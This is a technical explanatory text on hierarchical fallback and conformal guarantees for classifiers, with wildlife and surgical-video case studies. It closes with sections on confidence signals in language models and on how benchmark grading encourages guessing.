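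The benefit of fallback also depends on how much a near miss matters. Goren and colleagues repeated the ImageNet comparison with a risk measure that penalizes calling a Labrador a golden retriever less than calling it a snake. Climbing's improvement over plain abstention shrank to 4.7%, and Max-Coverage's to 3.3%. So much of the gain under the stricter score seems to come from avoiding confusion between closely related classes.

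A classifier's training method mattered more than the choice between Climbing and Max-Coverage. Goren and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture, one trained with a given method and one without it.

| Training method | Models | Median improvement in accuracy | Median improvement in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (learning to match images with text), plus a final layer trained on ImageNet | 16 | 7.9% | 38.1% |
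| Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet | 61 | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| Semi-supervised learning, which adds images without reliable labels | 11 | 4.1% | 19.0% |
| Distillation | 42 | 1.5% | 11.7% |
| Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images | 8 | 0.9% | 5.9% |

Better accuracy alone reduces the area, so these figures do not isolate the quality of the confidence scores. But accuracy does not explain all of the improvement, since semi-supervised learning improved accuracy twice as much as pretraining did, while the two improved the area about equally. CLIP models with the final layer did 45% better on average than the same models without it, and they ranked their right answers above their wrong ones more reliably. Training a network for fallback, by having it predict the lowest category that two images share, improved the area by only 3% to 5%.

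Goren and colleagues also plotted expected calibration error against the share of information kept. Averaged over the ImageNet models, this calibration error was lower with Climbing than with plain abstention at nearly every point. Some of this improvement may again come from the temperature scaling built into Climbing.

### Learning which level to report

A developer can also train a second network to choose the level. In 2019, Iqbal and Gall, in *Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy-Specificity Trade-offs*, proposed a small network that receives the classifier's probabilities at every level and outputs a preference for each level. Its training targets come from the classifier's own successes and failures:

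1. For each labelled image, find the most probable class at the deepest level.
2. If that class is wrong, move up a level and check the most probable class there.
3. Stop at the first level where the answer is right, and train the selector to choose it.

An additional training term makes the selector favour either detail or accuracy, and changing this preference requires retraining. The system reports the most probable class at the chosen level. That class may not contain the most probable leaf, so the answer can be on a different branch from that leaf, as it can with Max-Coverage.

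Iqbal and Gall report better tradeoffs than DARTS on the set of 57 classes. Their selector could give answers at any average level of detail, while DARTS stopped at about 0.4 of the maximum information. But the results may not be directly comparable, because Iqbal and Gall count the information in every answer, right or wrong, while Deng and colleagues count it only in right ones. DARTS peaks at 0.412 on these classes by the stricter count, which suggests that the two curves measure different things. On 1,000 ImageNet classes in a 19-level hierarchy, the selector never exceeded 0.6 of the maximum information, which Iqbal and Gall attribute to the number of levels and to noisy labels.

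Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend fallback beyond trees of object names to surgical video in *Instance-preserving graded semantic reporting for surgical action triplets*. A full report names an instrument, its action and the tissue it acts on, such as a hook dissecting the gallbladder. The system can leave out the tissue, or both the tissue and the action. It scores each version of the report with a small network trained to predict whether that version would be right, rather than by summing class probabilities. It then caps the scores so that a fuller report never scores higher than a shorter one.

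Xue and colleagues tested a threshold rule equivalent to Climbing, an adaptation of DARTS, and a rule of their own called DELTA. DELTA chooses the report with the largest value of

w × p − λ × w × (1 − p),

where p is the score for the report being right and w is the share of the three fields it contains. DARTS charges the same λ for every error, whereas DELTA charges three times as much for a wrong full report as for a wrong instrument. For one prediction of a hook dissecting the gallbladder, adding the action improved on naming the instrument alone by 0.25, and adding both the action and the tissue improved on it by 0.21. DELTA therefore reported the hook and the dissection but not the tissue.

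On 5,641 frames from eight operations, a system that gave either a full report or none withheld 6,662 predictions. DELTA gave a correct partial report for 5,329 of them, or 80%. Under every rule, adding the middle option, instrument plus action, raised the number of correct reports per 100 frames, weighted by their detail, by 19 to 23. The weighted error rate changed by at most about one percentage point, and the number of correct full reports stayed the same or fell.

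Another approach changes what the classifier outputs. *H²EDL* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft classifier that assigns a probability of 0.4 to the Boeing 737-800. That number alone does not show whether the remaining 0.6 is on other versions of the 737 or on aircraft from other makers. Only the first case supports the answer "Boeing 737". The paper's method assigns part of the belief directly to broader categories, so its output can show how specific an answer the evidence supports. The paper also finds that leaf accuracy on existing benchmarks often depends mostly on a single coarse decision, which can hide improvements at the finer levels.

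### Fallback in wildlife photographs

The best-documented use of these rules is in wildlife monitoring. Google's *SpeciesNet*, the model behind the Wildlife Insights fallback described earlier, can replace a species label with a coarser one, going as far up as the kingdom, according to its documentation. It also uses a coarser label when the most likely species does not live in the country where the camera was placed. Birch and Morris write that agencies such as the Idaho Department of Fish and Game use the labels as a first pass to speed up checking by people.

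Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, provides an independent test on 31,131 photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi:

| SpeciesNet's answer | Share of images | Right when given |
|---|---|---|
| A species-level name | 57% | 93.6% |
| A coarser label | 39.5% | 80% |
| Blank, unclassified or a person | about 4% | – |

Counting correct coarser labels raised the share of right answers from about 53% to 85%, but the coarser labels were wrong about three times as often as the species names.

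Fergus counted all coarser labels as failures because the test was meant to send rangers alerts about particular species. "Bovidae family" is correct for a buffalo but would not trigger a buffalo alert. A regional model that covered only 33 kinds of animal identified the right one in 90% of images, so for this purpose a better specialist classifier was more useful than a well-chosen fallback. A person sorting thousands of photographs by hand might still find the family label useful.

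*Introducing TropiCam-AI* (Zampetti, Santini and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for identifying mammals and birds in the treetops of Central and South America. The system adds up probabilities one taxonomic level at a time until a category reaches 75%. For a partly hidden black spider monkey, the species score was 64.3%, so the system answered with the family, Atelidae, at 83.1%. Fallback raised accuracy on the test images from 90.7% to 95.0%.

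The answers behind that average varied widely in how specific they were. For *Cheracebus torquatus*, a titi monkey, the share of images with a correct answer rose from 0% to 58.6%, but most answers for this species identified only the order, primates. Accuracy fell slightly for two groups of birds. Climbing cannot cause such a drop because it never turns a correct leaf into a wrong category, but a rule that picks the strongest category at each level can, as with the husky that was labeled a cat.

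Zampetti and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.75 to balance correct answers against species-level detail, and they advise users to adjust it. On a separate set of photographs from the Brazilian Amazon, raising the threshold to 0.95 increased the share of animal sightings with a correct answer from 83.7% to 93.3%, but it also produced more answers above the species level.

### When the hierarchy does not match the confusions

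All these rules work best when the classes that a model confuses are close together in the hierarchy. Biological taxonomy follows descent, and Zampetti and colleagues note that unrelated species can evolve to look alike. Fergus lists the most common mistakes of the regional African model, and they show how much the outcome can vary:

| True animal | Mistaken for | Images | Lowest category covering both |
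|---|---|---|---|
| Impala | Common duiker | 93 | Bovids (a family) |
| Spotted hyena | Jackal | 90 | Carnivores (an order) |
| Aardvark | Giant pangolin | 76 | Mammals (a class) |

When a model has narrowed an animal down to an impala or a duiker, it can fall back to "bovid", which still rules out most other mammals. If the two candidates are an aardvark and a pangolin, it has to fall back to "mammal", even though it has only two candidates left. SpeciesNet sometimes assigned African antelopes to the deer family, which they resemble but do not belong to. A label one level higher would have been correct.

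A developer could instead build the hierarchy by grouping classes that the classifier confuses, such as aardvarks and pangolins. Fallback would then keep more information, but the new category would have no familiar name, so the system would have to list its members. The hierarchy could also keep both groupings by giving a class two parents, one for its descent and one for its appearance. DARTS and Max-Coverage can use such a structure without changes, because they compare categories anywhere in the hierarchy. Climbing would need an extra rule for choosing which parent to follow.

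## What a guaranteed error rate does and does not promise

The wildlife systems' developers chose their thresholds by judgement or by trying several values. Conformal methods calculate the threshold from labelled examples, with a proven limit on how often the answers will be wrong. The limit holds for any classifier, even one whose probabilities are badly off. But it applies only to the average error rate, and it does not guarantee how specific the answers will be.

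### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It produces a list of classes that contains the true one with a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate that the user chooses:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that the classifier did not train on.
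2. Give each example a score that is high when the classifier does badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability of the true class.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, list every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose there are nine calibration photographs, and the user accepts an error rate of 20%. The figures are invented, and the last column is for the fallback method described below.

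| Calibration photographs | Probability of the true class | Score | Lowest threshold at which Climbing is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7, all classified correctly | 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80, 0.69, 0.55 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 0 |
| 8, a malamute classified as a husky (0.45) | 0.30 | 0.70 | just above 0.45 |
| 9, a wolf classified as a husky ("dog" has 0.78) | 0.09 | 0.91 | just above 0.78 |

The position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so q is 0.70 and the list includes every class with a probability of at least 0.30. The earlier photograph had probabilities of 0.40 for husky, 0.35 for malamute, 0.15 for wolf and 0.10 for cat, so its list is "husky or malamute".

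The method works because the new photograph's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. In eight of those places, the score is no higher than q, so the list contains the true class. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate, but it requires the ten photographs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but if the calibration photographs come from one forest and the new ones from another, exchangeability generally fails and the error rate can exceed α.

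Guaranteeing a lower error rate requires more examples. With nine photographs and an error rate of 5%, the formula sets the cutoff at the tenth smallest score, but there are only nine, so the list has to include every class to keep the guarantee. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 examples.

The 80% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. For any one set, the long-run success rate follows a Beta(n + 1 − l, l) distribution, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With nine photographs, about one calibration set in 14 would give a success rate below 60%. With 1,000 examples and a target of 90%, Angelopoulos and Bates give a typical range of 88% to 92%.

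### A guaranteed threshold for fallback

Goren and colleagues adapt the method to a class hierarchy. For each calibration example, they find the lowest threshold at which the answer is right. If the most probable leaf is correct, that threshold is 0. Otherwise, it is just above the probability of the last wrong category on the way up the tree. They then sort these thresholds and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, as before.

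In the example, the eighth smallest threshold is just above 0.45. For the new photograph, "husky" has a probability of 0.40, so Climbing moves up and answers "dog", which has a probability of 0.75. In this small hierarchy, "dog" covers the same two classes as the conformal list.

This works because raising Climbing's threshold never makes a right answer wrong. Max-Coverage doesn't guarantee this, so a developer using it would have to record the lowest threshold at which the answer is right and stays right as the threshold rises.

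The theorem of Goren and colleagues assumes that the calibration examples and the test example are exchangeable. If C is the accuracy on new data for a given calibration set, then

P(|C − (1 − α)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ε is the margin around the target and δ is the chance of falling outside it. The user can fix any three of α, ε, δ and n, and the Beta distribution gives the fourth.

This statement is stronger than its assumptions support in two ways. Exchangeability is enough to guarantee the average accuracy, but the Beta distribution requires independent draws from one source. The proof also assumes that no two examples have the same lowest threshold, but every correctly classified photograph has a lowest threshold of 0. If a classifier names the right leaf 80% of the time and the target is 70%, the method sets the threshold to 0 and accuracy stays at 80%, which is above the target but not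 close to it.

Goren and colleagues compared their method with DARTS on 1,115 ImageNet classifiers. They repeated each test 1,000 times with 5,000 randomly drawn calibration images.

| Target accuracy | Distance from target, DARTS | Distance from target, conformal threshold | Information kept, DARTS | Information kept, conformal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14.52 points | 10.79 points | 0.97 | 1.00 |
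| 90% | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 99.5% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The distances at 70% are large because most of the classifiers were already more accurate than that. The distances of 0.02 are probably for accuracy averaged over the repeated runs, since single runs must vary more. With 5,000 calibration images, the Beta formula gives a standard deviation in accuracy of about 0.14 points at a 99% target and 0.42 points at a 90% target.

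The conformal threshold keeps clearly more information than DARTS only at strict targets. On the six iNat21 classifiers, it kept 0.69 of the information at a target of 99%, while DARTS kept 0.39. At 95%, DARTS kept slightly more.

DARTS can also tolerate somewhat inexact probabilities, because it sets λ, its penalty for errors, by the accuracy it measures on held-out images. However, the upper limit on λ is sure to be high enough only if the probabilities are accurate. With an overconfident classifier, accuracy may still be too low at that limit. In one example from Goren and colleagues, DARTS missed a 95% accuracy target with a large classifier called EVA-Giant. In another, with a ResNet-152, it answered with the root for every image. The conformal threshold has no such limit, because it can rise until every answer is the root.

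### A list, one category or several

A conformal answer can be a list of classes, a single category or a mixture of the two. In *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) let the user set the maximum number of categories in an answer. A limit of one gives a single node of the hierarchy, as in Climbing, while a limit of three might give "dogs, lynx and red fox".

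The limit on the number of categories matters when the plausible species are in distant branches of the hierarchy. For a photograph of *Lotus corniculatus*, a wild flower, the method limited to one category returned the root, which covers all 1,000 plant species in the dataset. The version allowed up to three categories returned three visually similar species, including the right one.

At a target of 90%, all the methods below included the true class about 90% of the time. The table shows how many classes the average answer covered.

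| Dataset | Classes in total | Any list | One category | Up to three categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Caltech-256 (everyday objects) | 256 | 1.9 | 44.7 | 20.3 |
| PlantCLEF 2015 (plants) | 1,000 | 25.5 | 520.9 | 389.7 |

PlantCLEF is the hardest case, since the classifier predicts the right species only 42% of the time and the hierarchy has just three levels (family, genus and species). The unrestricted lists rule out far more species but leave a reader about 25 names to go through.

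The 90% also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The single-category answers contained an average of 521 of the 1,000 species, which suggests that about half of them were the root, which contains every species and is therefore always right. If so, all the errors were in the other half, and about one in five of those informative answers was wrong. Mortier and colleagues did find that larger answers were right more often on PlantCLEF, with a correlation of 0.34, this method's highest across their six datasets.

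Their method includes a random draw that sometimes replaces the chosen category with the one below it. Without the draw, the average PlantCLEF answer covered 999 species, because the method scores each calibration photograph by the probability of the first right category. That probability is often close to 1 even for easy photographs, so the threshold also ends up close to 1. But with the draw, the same photograph can receive different answers on different runs. Goren and colleagues avoid both problems by recording the probability of the last wrong category instead.

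den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, choose among several ways of dividing up the classes. In the small hierarchy above, one division is husky, malamute, wolf and cat, and another is dog, wolf and cat. The method makes a conformal list for each division and picks the one with the lowest cost, which is the number of items plus β times the number of classes they cover. At the earlier cut-off of 0.30, the first division gives "husky, malamute" and the second gives "dog". Both cover two classes, but "dog" is one item, so it wins.

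Picking the best of several lists can break the guarantee, because the shortest list may be short only because it leaves out the true class. Scoring each calibration example by its worst result across all the divisions prevents this. All the lists then contain the true class with a probability of at least 1 − α, so the guarantee holds whichever one is picked. On ImageNet, with a target of 98%, the chosen list contained the true class only 93.2% of the time without this correction.

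With the correction, the average mixed answer had 3.7 items and covered 86 classes, while an ordinary conformal list had 11 items and covered 11 classes. Replacing the ordinary list with the lowest category containing every item gave one item covering 345 classes. The mixed answers are shorter than ordinary lists but much less specific. The researchers preferred them to ordinary lists for 71% of ImageNet samples, but they were judging their own method and could tell which answer came from it.

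### Conformal risk control and Learn-Then-Test

Split conformal prediction counts every wrong answer equally. Conformal risk control, which *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced, limits the average of a loss that can take intermediate values. As *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) explains, it needs a loss and a rule with an adjustable setting, such as a threshold, whose answers only get broader as the setting rises. The loss must have a maximum B and must never increase as the answers get broader. The method picks the lowest threshold θ for which

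(L_1(θ) + … + L_n(θ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where L_i(θ) is the loss on calibration example i. The extra B allows for the worst possible result on the new input. The expected loss on that input is then at most α.

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, this gives the same threshold as before. With nine photographs and α at 0.2, the sum of losses plus 1 can be at most 2, so the threshold may leave one calibration error. With a threshold just above 0.45, the only remaining error is the wolf.

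*Conformal Risk Control* applies the method to ImageNet with a loss based on distance in the tree. The loss is the number of steps from the answer to the nearest category that contains the true class, divided by the depth of the tree. In the small hierarchy, which has three levels below the root, calling a malamute a husky costs 1/3 and calling a wolf a husky costs 2/3. The nine photographs then have a total loss of 1 with no fallback, which meets the limit of 0.2. At the same α, the system had to answer "dog" before, but with this loss it can name a breed every time. This loss is useful when near misses do little harm, but a limit of 0.2 on distance does not mean that 80% of answers are right.

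Because the method allows for the worst case, it is conservative when there are few calibration examples. In a test on CIFAR-100 with 50 calibration examples and a target of 15%, the average loss was 14.21%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* calculates how much of the permitted loss remains unused for each possible new example and uses that amount to give more specific answers. This raised the average loss to 14.95% and cut the average answer from 10.8 classes to 8.9 while keeping the guarantee.

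Raising the threshold can increase the share of wrong answers among those given, since it may remove proportionally more right answers than wrong ones. The original form of conformal risk control cannot limit quantities that can get worse in this way as the threshold rises. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends it to such losses and to rules with several adjustable settings, which could include a separate threshold for each level of a hierarchy.

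Learn-Then-Test, from *Learn then Test* (2021), can also handle them. It is the better choice when a developer wants assurance about the particular threshold in use, not an average over possible calibration sets. In the version that tests thresholds in a fixed order, it works as follows:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. Start with the strictest. Use a statistical test to check whether its true risk is below α.
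3. If it passes, go on to the next strictest. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true risk of the chosen threshold is at most α.

*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) applies it to a digital assistant that stores responses to common requests. A classifier identifies the request, and the assistant uses a stored response if the classifier's confidence is high enough. With 549 calibration requests and δ at 0.1, a standard test requires the observed error rate to be 4.6 percentage points below the limit. For a limit of 10%, the chosen threshold let the assistant answer 94% of requests. Testing all 100 candidate thresholds with a correction for the number of tests widened the margin to 7.9 points and reduced the share of requests answered to 74%.

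An ordinary conformal method gave the assistant an average of 1.67 possible requests at the same error rate. A person could choose from such a list, but it does not help a system that has to carry out one request.

Basu's limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all requests, including those the assistant passes to a larger model. On a second dataset, with only 134 calibration requests, the best methods answered 18.5% of requests at a limit of 10%. More than half of those answers could be wrong without exceeding the limit. The guarantee for fallback has the same weakness, because it counts the root as a correct answer. If 40% of a system's answers are the root, an overall error rate of 1% means that 1.7% of its informative answers are wrong.

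### What an average can hide

Suppose a system is right on 95% of daytime photographs and 45% of night-time ones. If nine tenths of the photographs are taken by day, it is right 90% of the time overall (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90), so a 90% conformal guarantee still holds. But a ranger who checks the camera after dark will find the system wrong more often than right. Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme case, in which the method always succeeds for 90% of people and always fails for the other 10%.

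An ideal guarantee would apply to each input separately. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, note that an exact guarantee like this is impossible without assumptions about the data, because the calibration set almost never contains the same input twice. For any photograph, we can imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in that nearly identical pictures all show cats. A calibration set would almost certainly contain none of these pictures, so it would look the same in both worlds, and the system would give the same answer. To be right in the second world, that answer has to include "cat". The same is true of every other class, so most of the time the answer would have to include them all, which in a hierarchy means returning the root. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025)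 calls such an answer trivial.

A developer can rule out the imagined world by assuming that similar photographs have similar labels, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. Barber and colleagues instead look for weaker guarantees that are possible without such an assumption.

One practical compromise is to calibrate separately for each group of inputs, such as day and night photographs, so that each group has its own threshold and guarantee. The system must know an input's group before it answers, and the guarantee does not extend to subgroups, such as night photographs taken in rain.

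Separate calibration also needs far more labelled data. Basu tried to certify each of eight kinds of request at an error limit of 10%. Only one succeeded, a calendar request with 167 calibration examples. The others had 32 to 78 examples each, and Basu estimates that the test needs about 120. Split conformal prediction can set a threshold with fewer examples, but the true success rate is then less certain. With 32 examples and a target of 90%, its standard deviation is about five percentage points.

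Developers can still look for groups with higher error rates without guaranteeing a rate for each group. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest measuring the success rate separately for short and long lists. The equivalent for fallback is measuring accuracy at each level of the hierarchy. This would have revealed that coarser labels were wrong more often than species names in Fergus's test of SpeciesNet.

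### The price of poor confidence

Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise. The lists then contain random classes and are long enough to include the right one at the stated rate. With fallback, poor confidence scores lead to a higher threshold and vaguer answers.

Models A and B from the discussion of calibration lose different amounts of detail under the same guarantee. With a target of 90%, the conformal threshold for Model A must be just above its constant confidence of 0.8, which coarsens all 100 answers. The threshold for Model B is just above 0.97, which coarsens only the 20 errors. The guarantee is equally valid for both, but Model B keeps more detail because it ranks its answers better, even though only Model A is calibrated.

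Confidence scores can be far from the true probabilities of being correct. Basu's classifier mostly had confidences between 0.15 and 0.65, although it was right more than 90% of the time. The certified threshold for a 10% error limit was 0.21, which would seem far too low if someone read it as a probability of being correct.

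## How language models signal confidence

An image classifier computes a probability for every class on its list, so each answer comes with a confidence score. A language model has no list of possible answers. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its softmax output covers only the next token. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of one exact string, but the same fact can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model gives "14 March 1879" a probability of 0.4, "March 14, 1879" 0.3 and "He was born on 14 March 1879" 0.2. The total probability of that date is then at least 0.9, although no single wording exceeds 0.4. Nobody can list every wording of an answer, so developers rely on indirect signals.

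### Four signals

Token probability is the cheapest signal, because the model computes it anyway. For an answer with tokens t_1 to t_m,

log p(answer) = Σ log p(t_i | question, t_1 … t_(i−1)).

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) expresses the probability of a text as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Longer answers therefore tend to have lower probabilities. Three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten give 0.35. Researchers often average the log-probabilities over the tokens to correct for length, but the average can hide an uncertain token. If nine tokens in a ten-token sentence are certain and the tenth, the day of the month, has a probability of 0.3, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.89 per token.

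Self-evaluation measures confidence by asking the model a second question. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true, and used the probability of "True" as the score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) instead asks the model in a separate conversation whether it knows the answer. The score is P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), so a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a confidence of 0.75.

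Semantic entropy measures agreement among repeated answers. It relies on a pattern that *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes: when a model lacks the knowledge to answer, its answers are often arbitrary and contradict one another. The calculation has three steps:

1. Ask the same question several times, letting the model draw each token at random according to its probabilities.
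2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares, in the same way as for class probabilities.

Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "90% sure" or "I might be mistaken". In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) give a model the claims from its own answer and ask it to score each one. This works even when a developer can see only the model's text. But the model generates the score as text, so it need not match the token probabilities. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that comparisons of stated confidence with token probabilities have found both agreement and gaps.

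### Twenty answers to one question

Suppose a developer asks a model twenty times for Albert Einstein's date of birth. The answers below are invented, but the set-up follows an example in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*.

| Grouped by | Groups (number of answers) | Largest share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "14 March 1879" (5), "March 14, 1879" (3), "10 March 1879" (5), "14 May 1879" (4), "2 April 1879" (3) | 25% | 2.29 bits |
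| Full date | 14 March (8), 10 March (5), 14 May (4), 2 April (3) | 40% | 1.90 bits |
| Month and year | March (13), May (4), April (3) | 65% | 1.28 bits |
| Year | 1879 (20) | 100% | 0 |

Grouping answers by meaning lowers the entropy because two ways of writing 14 March no longer count as a disagreement. The model's answers differ on the day but all give the same year, so a system that falls back to coarser answers could answer "1879". The paper requires at least 16 of the 20 answers to agree, and the year is the most specific level that meets this threshold.

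Twenty samples give only a rough estimate. The 40% share for 14 March has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and reducing that to five points would take almost 100 samples.

### Why repeated samples are not an ensemble

All twenty answers come from one set of weights, so as the number of samples grows, the share of answers with each meaning approaches the probability that this one model assigns to that meaning. A deep ensemble compares the probabilities of separately trained models. In the entropy split described earlier, a single model has no mutual information, because there are no other models whose predictions could differ from its own. All its semantic entropy counts as expected entropy, which researchers usually interpret as aleatoric.

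Suppose one training run produces a model that always answers "1879" and another produces a model that always answers "1878". Each has a semantic entropy of zero, but an ensemble of the two would have one bit of mutual information. A model can also have high semantic entropy without lacking any knowledge. For example, when asked to name any physicist born in the nineteenth century, it may give twenty different answers, all correct.

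When a question has only one right answer, disagreement among samples often comes from missing knowledge. A model that never learned a person's birthday will spread its probability over many dates. Separately trained models may spread it in much the same way, so an ensemble would show little disagreement, as in Young's experiment. Semantic entropy can therefore detect ignorance that mutual information misses, but it cannot distinguish that ignorance from the disagreement among samples that arises when a question has several good answers.

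Some methods fall between the two. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (Flores, Spinoso-Di Piano and Cheung, 2026) computes several scores from answers sampled with dropout switched on, as in Monte Carlo dropout.

### Calibration and ranking in practice

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A year later, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training.

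Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* why pretraining favours calibration. If a model gives some group of statements too much probability overall, scaling that probability down improves its predictions, so training tends to remove the error. Post-training has other goals, and according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), it tends to concentrate a model's probability on one answer, which makes the model more overconfident.

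After post-training, agreement between a model's answers still carries information about whether they are correct. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system gave the first answer if the model judged them consistent and abstained otherwise. The shares below are derived from two sets of published scores, one with a one-point penalty for errors and one without.

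| Model | Right, single answer | Wrong, single answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For every model, the consistency check removed more wrong answers than right ones. With GPT-5, it removed 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per 100 questions. Yet a quarter of GPT-5's remaining answers were wrong, because the model had classified pairs of mistaken answers as consistent.

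Most of the AUROC values that Yona and colleagues collected from earlier studies lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies.

Yona and colleagues simulated the effect of such values using a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. Withholding enough answers to reduce the error rate to 5% also discards 52% of the right ones. Out of 100 questions, the model would give about 36 right answers and two wrong ones, and withhold 39 right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss of right answers is about 28%, and it falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches 0.95. The simulation imitates one published calibration plot, so the loss could differ at the same AUROC if the confidence scores were distributed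 differently.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. Yona and colleagues cite studies in which longer reasoning led to more factual errors and fewer appropriate abstentions. They also cite studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models did, so a reasoning model can make more mistakes and still give users better warning of them.

### Why grading rewards guessing

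Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident errors to both training stages. Pretraining produces errors because some facts follow no pattern. A model that has never seen a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from 364 wrong ones, and so cannot reliably produce the right one. The paper proves that, for a calibrated model,

error rate in generated text ≳ 2 × error rate in judging whether a statement is valid.

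In a simplified setting, a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. For example, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but common tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gave any credit for "I don't know", and that credit was partial. The other nine marked answers strictly right or wrong. This kind of grading also discourages coarser answers. A model asked for a birthday may earn a point by guessing "September 30", but it earns none for "sometime in autumn".

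OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models' SimpleQA results from the GPT-5 system card, the safety and performance report published with GPT-5. o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate. If a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and declining scored zero, o4-mini would average −0.51 per question and gpt-5-thinking-mini −0.04.

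Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which turns Chow's rule into exam instructions. If an error loses t / (1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than t. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points set the threshold at 50%, 75% and 90%.

In the 2026 experiment, the four models abstained more often as the stated penalty for errors rose. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score was 0.18, compared with 0.05 when the instructions did not mention the penalty. But the models were overconfident even when told the penalty. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

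### Objections to the guessing argument

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that the benefit of guessing over declining depends on the question format. On a question with four options, a random guess scores 0.25 on average, so guessing is better than declining even for a model with no relevant knowledge. When the model has to write its own answer, a random guess scores almost nothing, so guessing helps only if the model has some information.

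Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that better incentives cannot remove the cause of false answers. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, always has to continue the text. In their view, its probabilities reflect patterns in language and contain no usable information about which facts the model has learned. They report that an external checker, which compared each claim with a structured store of facts, prevented every false answer in their tests.

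The argument about architecture is too strong. "I don't know" is also a continuation, and gpt-5-thinking-mini gave an answer like this to half the SimpleQA questions. If a model's signals contained no information about its errors, their AUROC would be about 0.5, well below the published range. The checker's success shows that a reliable source of facts helps, not that the model's own signals are useless.

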